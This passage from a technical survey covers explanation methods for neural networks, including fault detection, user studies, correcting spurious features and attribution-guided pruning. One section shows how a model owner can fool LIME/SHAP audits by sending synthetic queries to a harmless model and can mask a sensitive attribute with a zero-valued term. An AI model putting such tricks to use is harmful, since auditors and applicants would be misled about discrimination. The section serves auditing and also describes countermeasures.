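Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for an unknown fault. The medians allow a less negative conclusion, because people who saw heatmaps or TCAV without a warning rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. The explanations seem to have made some of them more cautious, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

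### Signs that a program can detect

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measures underestimate the explanations. They repeated the measurements with artificial heatmaps and found that pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, against 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images. The scale of the scores may explain the discrepancy. SSIM contains the factor discussed in the previous section, and its constant C dominates when the heatmaps vary little. For two unrelated maps with variances of 0.0001 and C = 0.01, the factor is 0.01/0.0102, or 0.98. Similarity scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

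Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, in which a classifier learns to recognise faulty models from their explanations. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

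| Dataset and artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square in the corner | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise over the whole image | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

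Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier still recognised faulty models at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to unaffected classes. The researchers could see no obvious sign of a fault in these heatmaps. On dSprites, the classifier was right only 59% to 69% of the time.

This shows that heatmaps can contain traces of a fault that people cannot see, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to find an unknown fault. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models that they had labelled as faulty or sound for one artefact, and tested it on the same artefact. An engineer with a single model and no suspected artefact has no such examples. One who could produce them would already know the artefact, and could check the model more easily by pasting it into a few images. The classifier may also have picked up some other effect of training on altered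 images.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people mostly failed to reject faulty models, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a specially trained program could often recognise them. The second result would be useful only if someone showed that a detector trained on some artefacts also finds others.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

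Many users of attribution want to decide whether to accept a particular prediction rather than find a systematic fault. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) summarise two of their group's studies of such decisions and conclude that popular general-purpose explanations did not help.

The first study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), repeated an earlier experiment on online fraud under more realistic conditions. The earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), gave three professional fraud analysts explanations from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. It reported higher accuracy with explanations, but half of the transactions were fraudulent. In the 2022 study, which used the same analysts, only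 15% of transactions were fraudulent, as in their real work, and the analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Rejecting a genuine 1,000-dollar order costs the shop more than rejecting a genuine 10-dollar order, but both errors reduce accuracy equally. With 500 transactions in each condition, they found no evidence that any explanation improved on showing the model's score alone. Sérgio Jesus of the fraud-detection company Feedzai worked on both experiments, so the second partly overturns a favourable result of his own. The second experiment included only three analysts, so explanations might still help others.

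The second study, *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), concerned matching papers to reviewers but used a simpler task that 271 crowdworkers could do online. Each participant read a summary and chose which of three news articles it described, with the help of a model's similarity scores. In the hard questions, all three articles covered the same topic, and the one with the highest score was correct only a third of the time.

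Participants who also saw SHAP highlights were less accurate than those who saw only the scores. Highlights designed for the task, which marked the passages most similar to the summary, made people faster and more accurate. Most participants in every group with highlights, including the SHAP group, said the highlights helped. In an example from Chen and Talwalkar, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, and SHAP did not visibly highlight the mention. SHAP may still have explained the model's scores faithfully. If the model gave all three articles similar scores because they shared a topic, a faithful explanation would highlight the shared words, which don't help anyone choose between the articles.

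Neither study asked people to find a fault in the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing whether people could work out a model's rule from its explanations. Its 200 participants saw wavy lines with a highlighted section and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each line to class A or class B. The AI's choice depended on whether one short section of the line contained a peak or a valley. For some participants the highlight covered this section exactly, while for others the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the section by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

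| Overlap with the true section | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the rule | Participants who agreed they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not given here |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

More accurate highlights clearly helped when the overlap rose from 70% to 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so small gains in faithfulness may not matter to users. Participants' scores also varied widely around the averages. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others did little better than guessing.

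The third column matters most for finding unknown faults, because an engineer has to put the model's rule into words before anyone can judge whether it is legitimate. Nearly three quarters of participants couldn't do so even with perfect highlights. The highlights located the relevant feature without identifying it, much as a heatmap can point to the background of a photograph without revealing that the blur matters. The lines were deliberately unfamiliar, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. But the rule was also much simpler than most rules a trained network learns.

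### When the owner wants to hide the fault

So far, everyone involved has wanted to find the fault, but a lender whose model discriminates may prefer an explanation that makes the model look fair. Adebayo and colleagues cite several demonstrations that people can manipulate explanations, including 2020 work by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP and by Anders and colleagues on heatmaps.

LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The owner of a discriminatory model can exploit this by adding a program that recognises these inputs and sends them to a harmless model, while real applicants' data still goes to the discriminatory one. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless model.

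Another form changes the model's slopes without changing its predictions on real data. Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 3s + m, where s is a sensitive attribute and m is monthly income. The records also contain a, annual income divided by twelve, which always equals m. For an applicant with s = 1 and m = a = 2, the score is 5. The lender now adds 10(m − a) to the formula. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes.

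| Model | s | m | a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3s + m | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Altered, 3s + m + 10(m − a) | 3 | 22 | −20 | 5 |

The scores come from gradient×input, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same values. The sensitive attribute had the largest absolute score in the original model and has the smallest in the altered one. The altered scores still add up to the output, so a conservation check doesn't detect the manipulation. They also correctly describe the altered formula, so it is hard to call the manipulation a lie.

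Comparing several explanation methods offers limited protection against hidden faults. In 2020, Botty Dimanov and his colleagues trained models that conceal unfairness from multiple methods at once.

The owner may not even need to alter the model. Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. When methods disagree, there is usually no agreed way to show that one is wrong, so the provider can choose the most convenient explanation. In the earlier example, the seller could do this by choosing which flat to compare theirs with.

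An auditor who can query the model does better to test it directly than to ask for an explanation. In the lending example, changing s from 1 to 0 while keeping both incomes fixed lowers the score by 3 in both the original and altered models. The queries must look like real applications, or the lender can send them to the harmless model too. Submitting them through the ordinary application process is also safer than using a special connection for auditors, because the lender could put a different model behind that connection.

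## Can attributions be used to correct or train a model?

The simplest way to repair a fault found in a model is to delete the affected training images and train again. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that this also discards the useful information in those images, and that retraining can take a lot of computation. Attribution allows more selective repairs, which suppress the spurious feature and keep the rest of the image.

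A repair has worked if the model does well on data where the spurious feature is absent or points to the wrong class. Ordinary test accuracy can't show this, because test images usually contain the same spurious feature as the training images. Test accuracy may fall after a successful repair, since the model no longer uses a shortcut that worked on those images.

### Four places for an explanation

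Weber and colleagues sort the methods by the part of training that the explanation changes.

| Where the explanation enters | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training images, or the mix of them | Paste the copyright tag onto photographs of other classes |
| Intermediate features | Activations in a hidden layer | Remove the part of the activations that encodes the tag |
| Loss | The quantity that training minimises | Penalise the model for reacting to the tag |
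| Gradients | The size of each parameter's update | Block updates to parameters that an earlier task needs |

A method can use more than one of these. *IMPACTX* (2025), for example, changes both the intermediate features and the loss.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the loss. An annotator first marks the input features that should not matter. The mask A has Aₙᵢ = 1 if feature i should not affect the prediction for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

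L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class k and 0 for the others, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability and the θⱼ are the network's parameters. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last discourages large weights. The middle term is new. It penalises the network if a small change in a marked feature would change its predictions.

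λ₁ controls how much the reasons count relative to the answers. Engineers normally choose such settings by validation accuracy, but the validation images may contain the same misleading feature. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. If λ₁ is far too high, the network fails to learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test ones. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

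The annotation can be sparse. On a set of tiny coloured images that two different rules could classify, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included some of them. Ross and colleagues also tried a method without annotation, in which they trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients, and trained another network with a penalty for relying on those features. One round was enough to recover from the grey squares. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks classifies for the right reasons, and in the last round some of the explanations pointed to the squares again.

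A penalty on gradients has a loophole, because it only controls slopes at the training examples. Suppose a watermark's brightness s is 0 or 1 in every training image, and the network adds

c(s) = 3s² − 2s³

to the class score. The slope is 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero too. A gradient heatmap would be blank at the watermark in every training image. Yet adding the watermark still raises the score by 1.

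Closing the loophole requires a smoother network, whose slopes cannot change so quickly between examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that such penalties need so much smoothing that performance suffers. They propose altering the irrelevant features during training and requiring the network to remain accurate. In the watermark example, changing s from 0 to 1 would expose the dependence. This method worked better than earlier ones in their experiments, and combining it with an explanation penalty worked best.

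### Removing the artefact from the activations

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduces Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which intervenes in a hidden layer. The engineer collects images with and without the artefact, records the layer's activations for each, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that represents the artefact.

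The projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces the activations a of every image with

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation vector of images without the artefact. The formula moves each image along v to the average artefact-free position and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. It needs no retraining.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes z from images that do contain the artefact. This adds the artefact to the activations, and training continues on these modified activations. If images of every class carry the artefact, it no longer helps predict the class, which encourages the network to use other features.

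For example, in a layer with two activations, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 2). If an image with the artefact has activations (4, 6), they lie 5 units further along v than z does. The projection subtracts 5v = (3, 4), which gives (1, 2) and removes the artefact.

In a skin image without the artefact, an irregular edge might raise the first activation from 1 to 3. The activations are then (3, 2), which lie 1.2 units further along v than z. The formula subtracts 1.2v and gives (2.28, 1.04). The edge's contribution to the first activation has shrunk from 2 to 1.28, so the repair has removed 36% of a useful signal from an image that needed no repair.

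The method assumes that the network encodes everything else in directions perpendicular to v, as its developers acknowledge. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) reports that projection can harm valid features when this assumption is false. It proposes applying the projection only under set conditions, such as when attribution shows that the artefact is relevant to the prediction. That would avoid projection for the image above, but it would not protect the irregular edge in an image that also contains the artefact.

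The direction v can also be wrong. A linear classifier uses some of its weights to cancel noise, as in Haufe and colleagues' suppressor variable example, so v may point partly towards the noise. In a lecture, Samek therefore recommends a different estimate of the direction. The lecture also describes a hybrid, RR-ClArC, which adds a penalty to the loss if the output changes when the activations move slightly along v. With this method, an annotator doesn't have to mark pixels, which helps with artefacts that have no fixed place in the image.

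### Correcting skin-lesion classifiers

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combines detection and correction in a cycle. A person inspects groups of heatmaps or the concepts in a hidden layer and picks out an artefact. The program estimates the artefact's direction v, and LRP traces that direction back to the pixels to produce a mask, so nobody has to draw one by hand. The engineer then corrects the model, measures what has changed and looks for the next artefact.

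They tried this on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. Some of the photographs already contain artefacts such as plasters, rulers and pen marks. For a controlled test, they also added the words "Clever Hans" to 10% of the melanoma images used in training. They retrained only the last layers of each network for ten rounds, and did the same with an uncorrected network for comparison.

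For each network, the first column of the table gives the share of LRP relevance that fell on the added words, and the second gives the accuracy when the words appeared on every test image. CDEP, another explanation penalty, measures a region's importance from the forward pass instead of from gradients.

| Correction | VGG-16: relevance | VGG-16: accuracy | ResNet-18: relevance | ResNet-18: accuracy | EfficientNet-B0: relevance | EfficientNet-B0: accuracy |
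|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 37.6% | 35.6% | 63.9% | 30.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 16.9% | 75.7% | 24.6% | 65.9% |
| CDEP | 78.4% | 18.9% | 22.2% | 59.4% | not tested | not tested |
| P-ClArC | 76.1% | 19.1% | 33.6% | 34.4% | 62.5% | 29.8% |
| A-ClArC | 75.5% | 21.0% | 38.4% | 45.3% | 65.6% | 79.4% |

The gradient penalty, a variant of the one by Ross and colleagues, was the most consistent method. It more than doubled accuracy on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, although ResNet-18's accuracy on the original test images fell from 89.5% to 84.8%. P-ClArC brought almost no improvement. Samek and Lapuschkin worked on both ClArC and this comparison, so a ranking unfavorable to their own method is more credible.

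The gains were much smaller for the artefacts that were in the data from the start. When VGG-16 was corrected for pen marks, plasters and rulers in turn, the share of relevance on plasters fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and on rulers from 24.2% to 8.5%. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5% on images with a pasted plaster, from 68.7% to 71.8% on images with a pasted ruler, and by 0.6 percentage points for pen marks. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed, at about 80%. Some of the remaining gap between pasted and original images may be unavoidable, because a pasted object can cover part of the lesion.

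A second dataset, of hand X-rays in five age groups, shows the risk of projection. P-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy from 13.6% to 25.0% on images with added words, but lowered it from 80.3% to 58.8% on the original X-rays. A-ClArC reached 64.7% with the added words and 81.8% on the originals. An overlap between the artefact's direction and useful features would explain the loss under P-ClArC.

### Why a better heatmap is not evidence of a repair

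On VGG-16, the gradient penalty removed most of the relevance from the added words, but the network still misclassified two thirds of the images that contained them. Someone who checked only the heatmaps would have thought the repair had worked. On EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the improvement was not visible in the heatmaps because the relevance on the words rose slightly.

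Pahde and colleagues suggest that ClArC encourages the network to develop other strategies rather than directly penalising attention to the artefact. The LRP rules may also contribute. Retraining didn't change the convolutional layers, so they still responded to the words, and rules that favour positive contributions tend to assign relevance wherever activations are strong.

Explanation penalties call for caution for a more basic reason. Training pushes the explanation directly towards the mask, so an improved explanation shows only that training reduced the penalty. The penalty can fall because the network relies less on the artefact, or because it relies on the artefact in a way that the explanation doesn't show, as with c(s). Measuring success with a different attribution method is a better check, but the VGG-16 result shows that it isn't enough.

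Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied the connection between heatmaps and performance systematically. In their artificial images, the network had to tell one cross from two. A box in the bottom corner gave away the answer in training, and its position was reversed in the validation and test images. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0 on the reversed images. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always wrong.)

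Explanation penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Scrambling every pixel outside the crosses during training was simpler and did reach it. Networks trained this way still produced heatmaps that highlighted the box on complete images.

Across all the artificial images, better heatmaps went with better accuracy. In the medical images, the disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, and that correlation changed between training and testing. The corrections still helped there, but Viviano and colleagues found no strong correspondence between how well the heatmaps matched the experts' masks and how well the models generalised. They had expected to find one when they began the project, and some of them had developed one of the penalties. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation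 may not be confined to a particular region. A hospital's scanner can change the contrast of the whole image, including the lungs, which the mask marks as relevant.

Research on text supports the same conclusion. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examined classifiers trained to rely on the words that people consider relevant. Some did better on texts from a new source, but not because they relied more on those words. Forcing them to do so reduced their performance on new sources. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) guided models' attention towards relevant words and found that the benefit depended on the model. BERT improved at recognising arguments, especially on unfamiliar topics. ModernBERT improved inconsistently, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, the two models that predict text from left to right, did not benefit.

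### Explanations as a training aid

Attribution can also guide training when nobody has found a fault in the model. *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2020), co-written by Binder, Lapuschkin and Samek, used LRP while training image classifiers that must learn a new class from as few as one example. It reports better results on images from unfamiliar domains. The gain was larger when the researchers combined LRP with feature-wise transformation, an existing technique for the same problem, which suggests the two help in different ways.

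An increase in accuracy doesn't show that the content of the explanations caused it. Several methods had improved the accuracy of models that answer questions about images by training them to rely on the regions that people found relevant. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) traced the improvement to regularisation, a general restraint on training that reduces overfitting. A simple scheme without any annotation came close to the best methods. Few-shot training needs a similar control, such as repeating the procedure with the LRP scores shuffled among the features.

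*Explain to Not Forget* (2022) addresses catastrophic forgetting by freezing the neurons that the old task needs, which means setting the gradients of their parameters to zero. In Samek's outline of the method, the engineer also prunes the rest of the network before training the next task.

Good performance on the old task is weak evidence for the attribution, because freezing the entire network would also preserve that performance. The scores are useful if they protect the old task while freezing fewer neurons. If each task uses 30% of the neurons, the network has room for three tasks, but if a better ranking reduces this to 20%, it has room for five. A test of the scores should therefore compare them with freezing an equal number of neurons chosen at random or by the size of their weights, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

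### Do methods without explanations work as well?

Researchers outside XAI have their own remedies for spurious features, most of which rely on dividing the data into groups. For example, if blond men are rare in the training images, a model trained to recognise blond hair may treat being male as evidence against it. If blond men make up 1% of the images and have an average loss of 3, while everyone else has a loss of 0.1, the overall average is only 0.129. Ordinary training minimises this average, so it gives little weight to the blond men. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the worst-off group, which here is 3. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

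Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD generates slightly altered images that change the model's decision and adds them to the training data with corrected labels. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using few images and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation data. The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent.

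This is the most direct evidence in favour of explanation-based correction, but it is weaker evidence for attribution, because the winning method, CFKD, uses altered images instead of attribution scores. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage, because in the comparison it was applied to an already biased model, whereas engineers usually apply it from the start of training. Delzer and Bender note that earlier independent benchmarks, which did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC, sometimes found ordinary training as good as the leading remedies.

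Altered images may succeed where attribution fails because they can show what kind of change matters, as well as where. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), co-written by Montavon, says that correction based on XAI has not yet reached its full potential. It adds that attributions can entirely miss some spurious behaviour, such as sensitivity to geometric transformations. For example, a mask that highlights parts of an image cannot show that a model is sensitive to the image's angle.

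All the methods in the comparison except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. SpRAy can supply these labels, but not reliably under such hard conditions. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the Reveal to Revise cycle to improve the labels. The extended cycle estimates the artefact's direction from the images already found, then uses that direction to search for images the first pass missed.

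Delzer and Bender also found that small groups make it hard to choose settings such as λ₁. If the validation set contains only five images of blond men, each one changes the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a setting may score best by luck. An engineer therefore needs more images in which the spurious feature is absent or reversed, at least to check the correction. But the same images can also be used to retrain the last layer without any explanations. With 200 of them, the engineer could retrain on half and use the other half to test whether the attribution-based correction does any better.

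## Can attributions decide which parts of a network to remove?

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. It is an easier test of attribution to set up than correcting a spurious feature, because the engineer can run the smaller network and measure how much worse it performs. If low attribution scores mark parts that the network doesn't need, removing those parts should reduce accuracy only slightly.

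### Pruning filters with LRP

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, were the first to use LRP for this purpose. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose some reference images and run them through the network.
2. For each image, give the correct class a relevance of 1 and pass it backwards with α = 1 and β = 0.
3. Add up the relevance within each filter.
4. Remove the lowest-scoring filters from anywhere in the network, along with their connections.
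5. Fine-tune the remaining network if there is enough data, then return to step 1.

Heatmaps usually start from the class score. Starting from 1 for every image instead keeps those that the network classifies confidently from counting more than others.

Step 4 can compare filters from different layers because conservation gives every layer the same total. Suppose one layer has two filters with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has four with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the two lowest-scoring filters takes both from the larger layer. If another method gave the smaller layer scores ten times too low, 0.06 and 0.04, the same step would remove both of its filters and disconnect the input from the output. Yeom and colleagues saw networks break this way when they used other criteria without rescaling the scores in each layer. LRP avoids the problem because the surviving filters share the whole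 total in the next round, so the last filter in a layer would have a score of 1.

But a common scale doesn't make the scores accurate. Each layer's scores add up to the same total regardless of how much of the layer is redundant. The average score is therefore lower in wider layers. It is 1/512 of the total in a layer of 512 filters and 1/64 in a layer of 64. This may be why pruning with LRP removed filters mainly from the upper layers of VGG-16, which are the widest.

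### How LRP compares with simpler criteria

Yeom and colleagues compared LRP with three common criteria. One removes the filters with the smallest weights, and another removes those with the smallest gradients. The third, the Taylor criterion, multiplies a filter's activation by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss would change without that filter, so it is a form of gradient×input. Yeom and colleagues rescaled the scores of these three criteria within each layer.

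Each step of the main experiments removed 5% of the original filters and then fine-tuned the network. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| VGG-16, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 99.4 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
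| VGG-16, Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 98.0 |

LRP did best in every row, but on VGG-16 it beat the next-best criterion by at most 2.5 points. Fine-tuning lets a network recover from many poor pruning choices, which narrows the differences between criteria.

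Two criteria that remove the same number of filters can also save different amounts of computation. On Scene 15, the VGG-16 pruned with LRP needed 6.9 billion operations per image, against 4.7 billion with the Taylor criterion and 15.5 billion before pruning, though it had slightly fewer parameters than the Taylor one. On ResNet-50, the networks pruned with LRP had more parameters and needed more operations than the Taylor ones, so part of their higher accuracy may come from their larger size. An engineer who wants a faster network should compare the criteria at equal computation.

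The differences were much larger without fine-tuning. Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, scored the filters on ten images per class and pruned the network to distinguish only those classes. They repeated this 20 times. LRP's largest advantage over the Taylor criterion was 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. Its largest advantage over weight size was 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2 points on the same networks. Each figure comes from the pruning rate that favoured LRP most, so it overstates the typical advantage.

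In another test, ten images each of cats and dogs were enough to adapt networks trained on ImageNet to tell the two apart. With LRP as the pruning criterion, accuracy stayed close to 100% as pruning progressed, while it fell significantly with the other criteria. On VGG-16, accuracy dropped suddenly in two of the 20 repetitions when about half the filters were gone, then recovered, and the researchers could not explain why.

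In experiments on small artificial datasets, the best criterion for choosing which neurons to remove depended on the number of reference examples. When researchers removed 1,000 of a network's 3,000 hidden neurons, weight size worked best with one example per class, since it needs no examples. With five or more, LRP was better. LRP also ranked neurons more consistently than the Taylor criterion. Across different sets of ten examples per class, its 250 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by 93% to 94%, compared with 46% to 51% for Taylor.

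Pruning by LRP and pruning by weight size often preserved accuracy about equally well on these datasets, but they removed almost entirely different neurons. Their lists of the first 250 neurons to remove overlapped by 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% on the three datasets, whereas two random lists would overlap by about 8%. Successful pruning is therefore only weak evidence that the scores describe what each neuron does.

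### Are the best rules for heatmaps also the best for pruning?

Yeom and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0 partly because the rule has a Deep Taylor derivation, and left open whether another would work better. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (2024), searched for the best rules directly. They divided each network into four groups of layers and tried different LRP rules in each group. For every combination they removed between 0% and 95% of the components in 20 steps, without fine-tuning, and averaged the accuracy:

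A = (1/m) Σᵢ accuracy(i/m), for i from 0 to m − 1

where m is the number of steps and i/m is the share of components removed. They then chose the combination with the highest A.

They found that the rules that give the best explanations are not necessarily the best for pruning, and in their summary they name the epsilon rule as a promising choice. This is plausible because noise that makes a heatmap unreadable matters less once the scores are summed over a filter and averaged over many images. However, using the epsilon rule with a tiny ε in every layer of a ReLU network gives almost the same scores as gradient×input, which closely resembles the Taylor criterion. LRP's large lead over that criterion in the earlier comparison may therefore come partly from the scoring target, the rescaling or the treatment of signs, rather than from the propagation rule alone.

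A component with a large negative score still affects the output, and other classes may depend on it. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 hides negative effects, as z⁺ did in the two-input example. Hatefi and colleagues achieved the highest pruning rates by keeping both signs and first removing the components with scores closest to zero.

Averaging can make such a component look unimportant. Their formula averages a component's scores over the reference images before taking the absolute value. Suppose a filter for pointed ears scores +4 on images of cats and −4 on images of corgis, where it counts as evidence against the correct class. The average is zero, so the filter is among the first removed, although removing it would make cats harder to recognise. Taking the absolute value for each image first would give an average of 4 and protect the filter.

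The researchers also compared LRP with random pruning and integrated gradients. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the convolutional networks could lose only a few per cent of their filters before accuracy fell, whichever method was used. With only three classes, they could lose far more, and attribution clearly beat random pruning because it identified the parts needed to recognise those classes. The vision transformer ViT-B-16 could lose more than the convolutional networks on all 1,000 classes, up to 20% of its components, with no meaningful drop in accuracy.

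For pruning, theory was less useful than measurement. Conservation solved a problem by putting the layers on a common scale, but the derivation did not identify the best rule. An engineer can easily correct this by trying several rules and keeping the one that preserves the most accuracy, ideally checking it on images not used to choose it.

### The examples determine what survives

Language models have billions of weights and can perform many tasks, so the choice of reference examples matters even more. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, apply LRP to individual weights in the Llama and OPT models. They use the same scoring procedure for three purposes and change only the text:

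- General text, such as Wikipedia articles, shows which weights the model can lose while keeping its overall abilities.
- Examples of one task show which weights that task needs.
- Toxic text, compared with general text, shows which weights to remove to make the model less toxic.

To reduce toxic output, the program uses the difference between each weight's scores on toxic text and on general text. If one weight scores 0.9 on toxic text and 0.8 on general text, and another scores 0.7 and 0.1, the second is better to remove, even though the first contributes more to the toxic output. The researchers report that the model becomes substantially smaller with minimal loss of performance. But they note that current hardware is poorly suited to networks with individual weights missing, so the smaller model is not necessarily faster.

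The earlier *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) ranks neurons only within each layer and removes the same share from every layer, without further training. Errors in how attribution scores are scaled between layers therefore don't affect which neurons it removes, but a layer full of important neurons loses the same share as a layer with many unimportant ones.

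### Pruning models that reason step by step

Chain-of-thought models generate intermediate steps before they answer, which takes a lot of compute. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores attention heads by ablation instead of LRP. It switches off one head at a time and measures how much the loss rises on a few hundred reasoning problems. This is practical for hundreds or thousands of heads, but far too slow for billions of weights.

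The program therefore converts each head's score Δ into a factor between 1 and 10 and multiplies it by the size of each weight w in that head:

S = |w| · (1 + 9 · (Δ − Δ_min) / (Δ_max − Δ_min))

It then removes the weights with the lowest S. A weight of 0.03 in the most important head has an S of 0.3 and is removed later than a weight of 0.2 in the least important head. The feed-forward layers have no heads, so their weights get the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

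The researchers compared this method, called CAP, with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its typical input. The table gives accuracy in per cent on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge).

| Model and share removed | GSM8K: Wanda | GSM8K: CAP | StrategyQA: Wanda | StrategyQA: CAP | ARC: Wanda | ARC: CAP |
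|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 10% | 59.5 | 71.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, 20% | 72.1 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, 50% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 51.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 10% | 46.4 | 45.7 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 20% | 43.6 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 11.5 | 27.3 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 44.7 | 52.6 |

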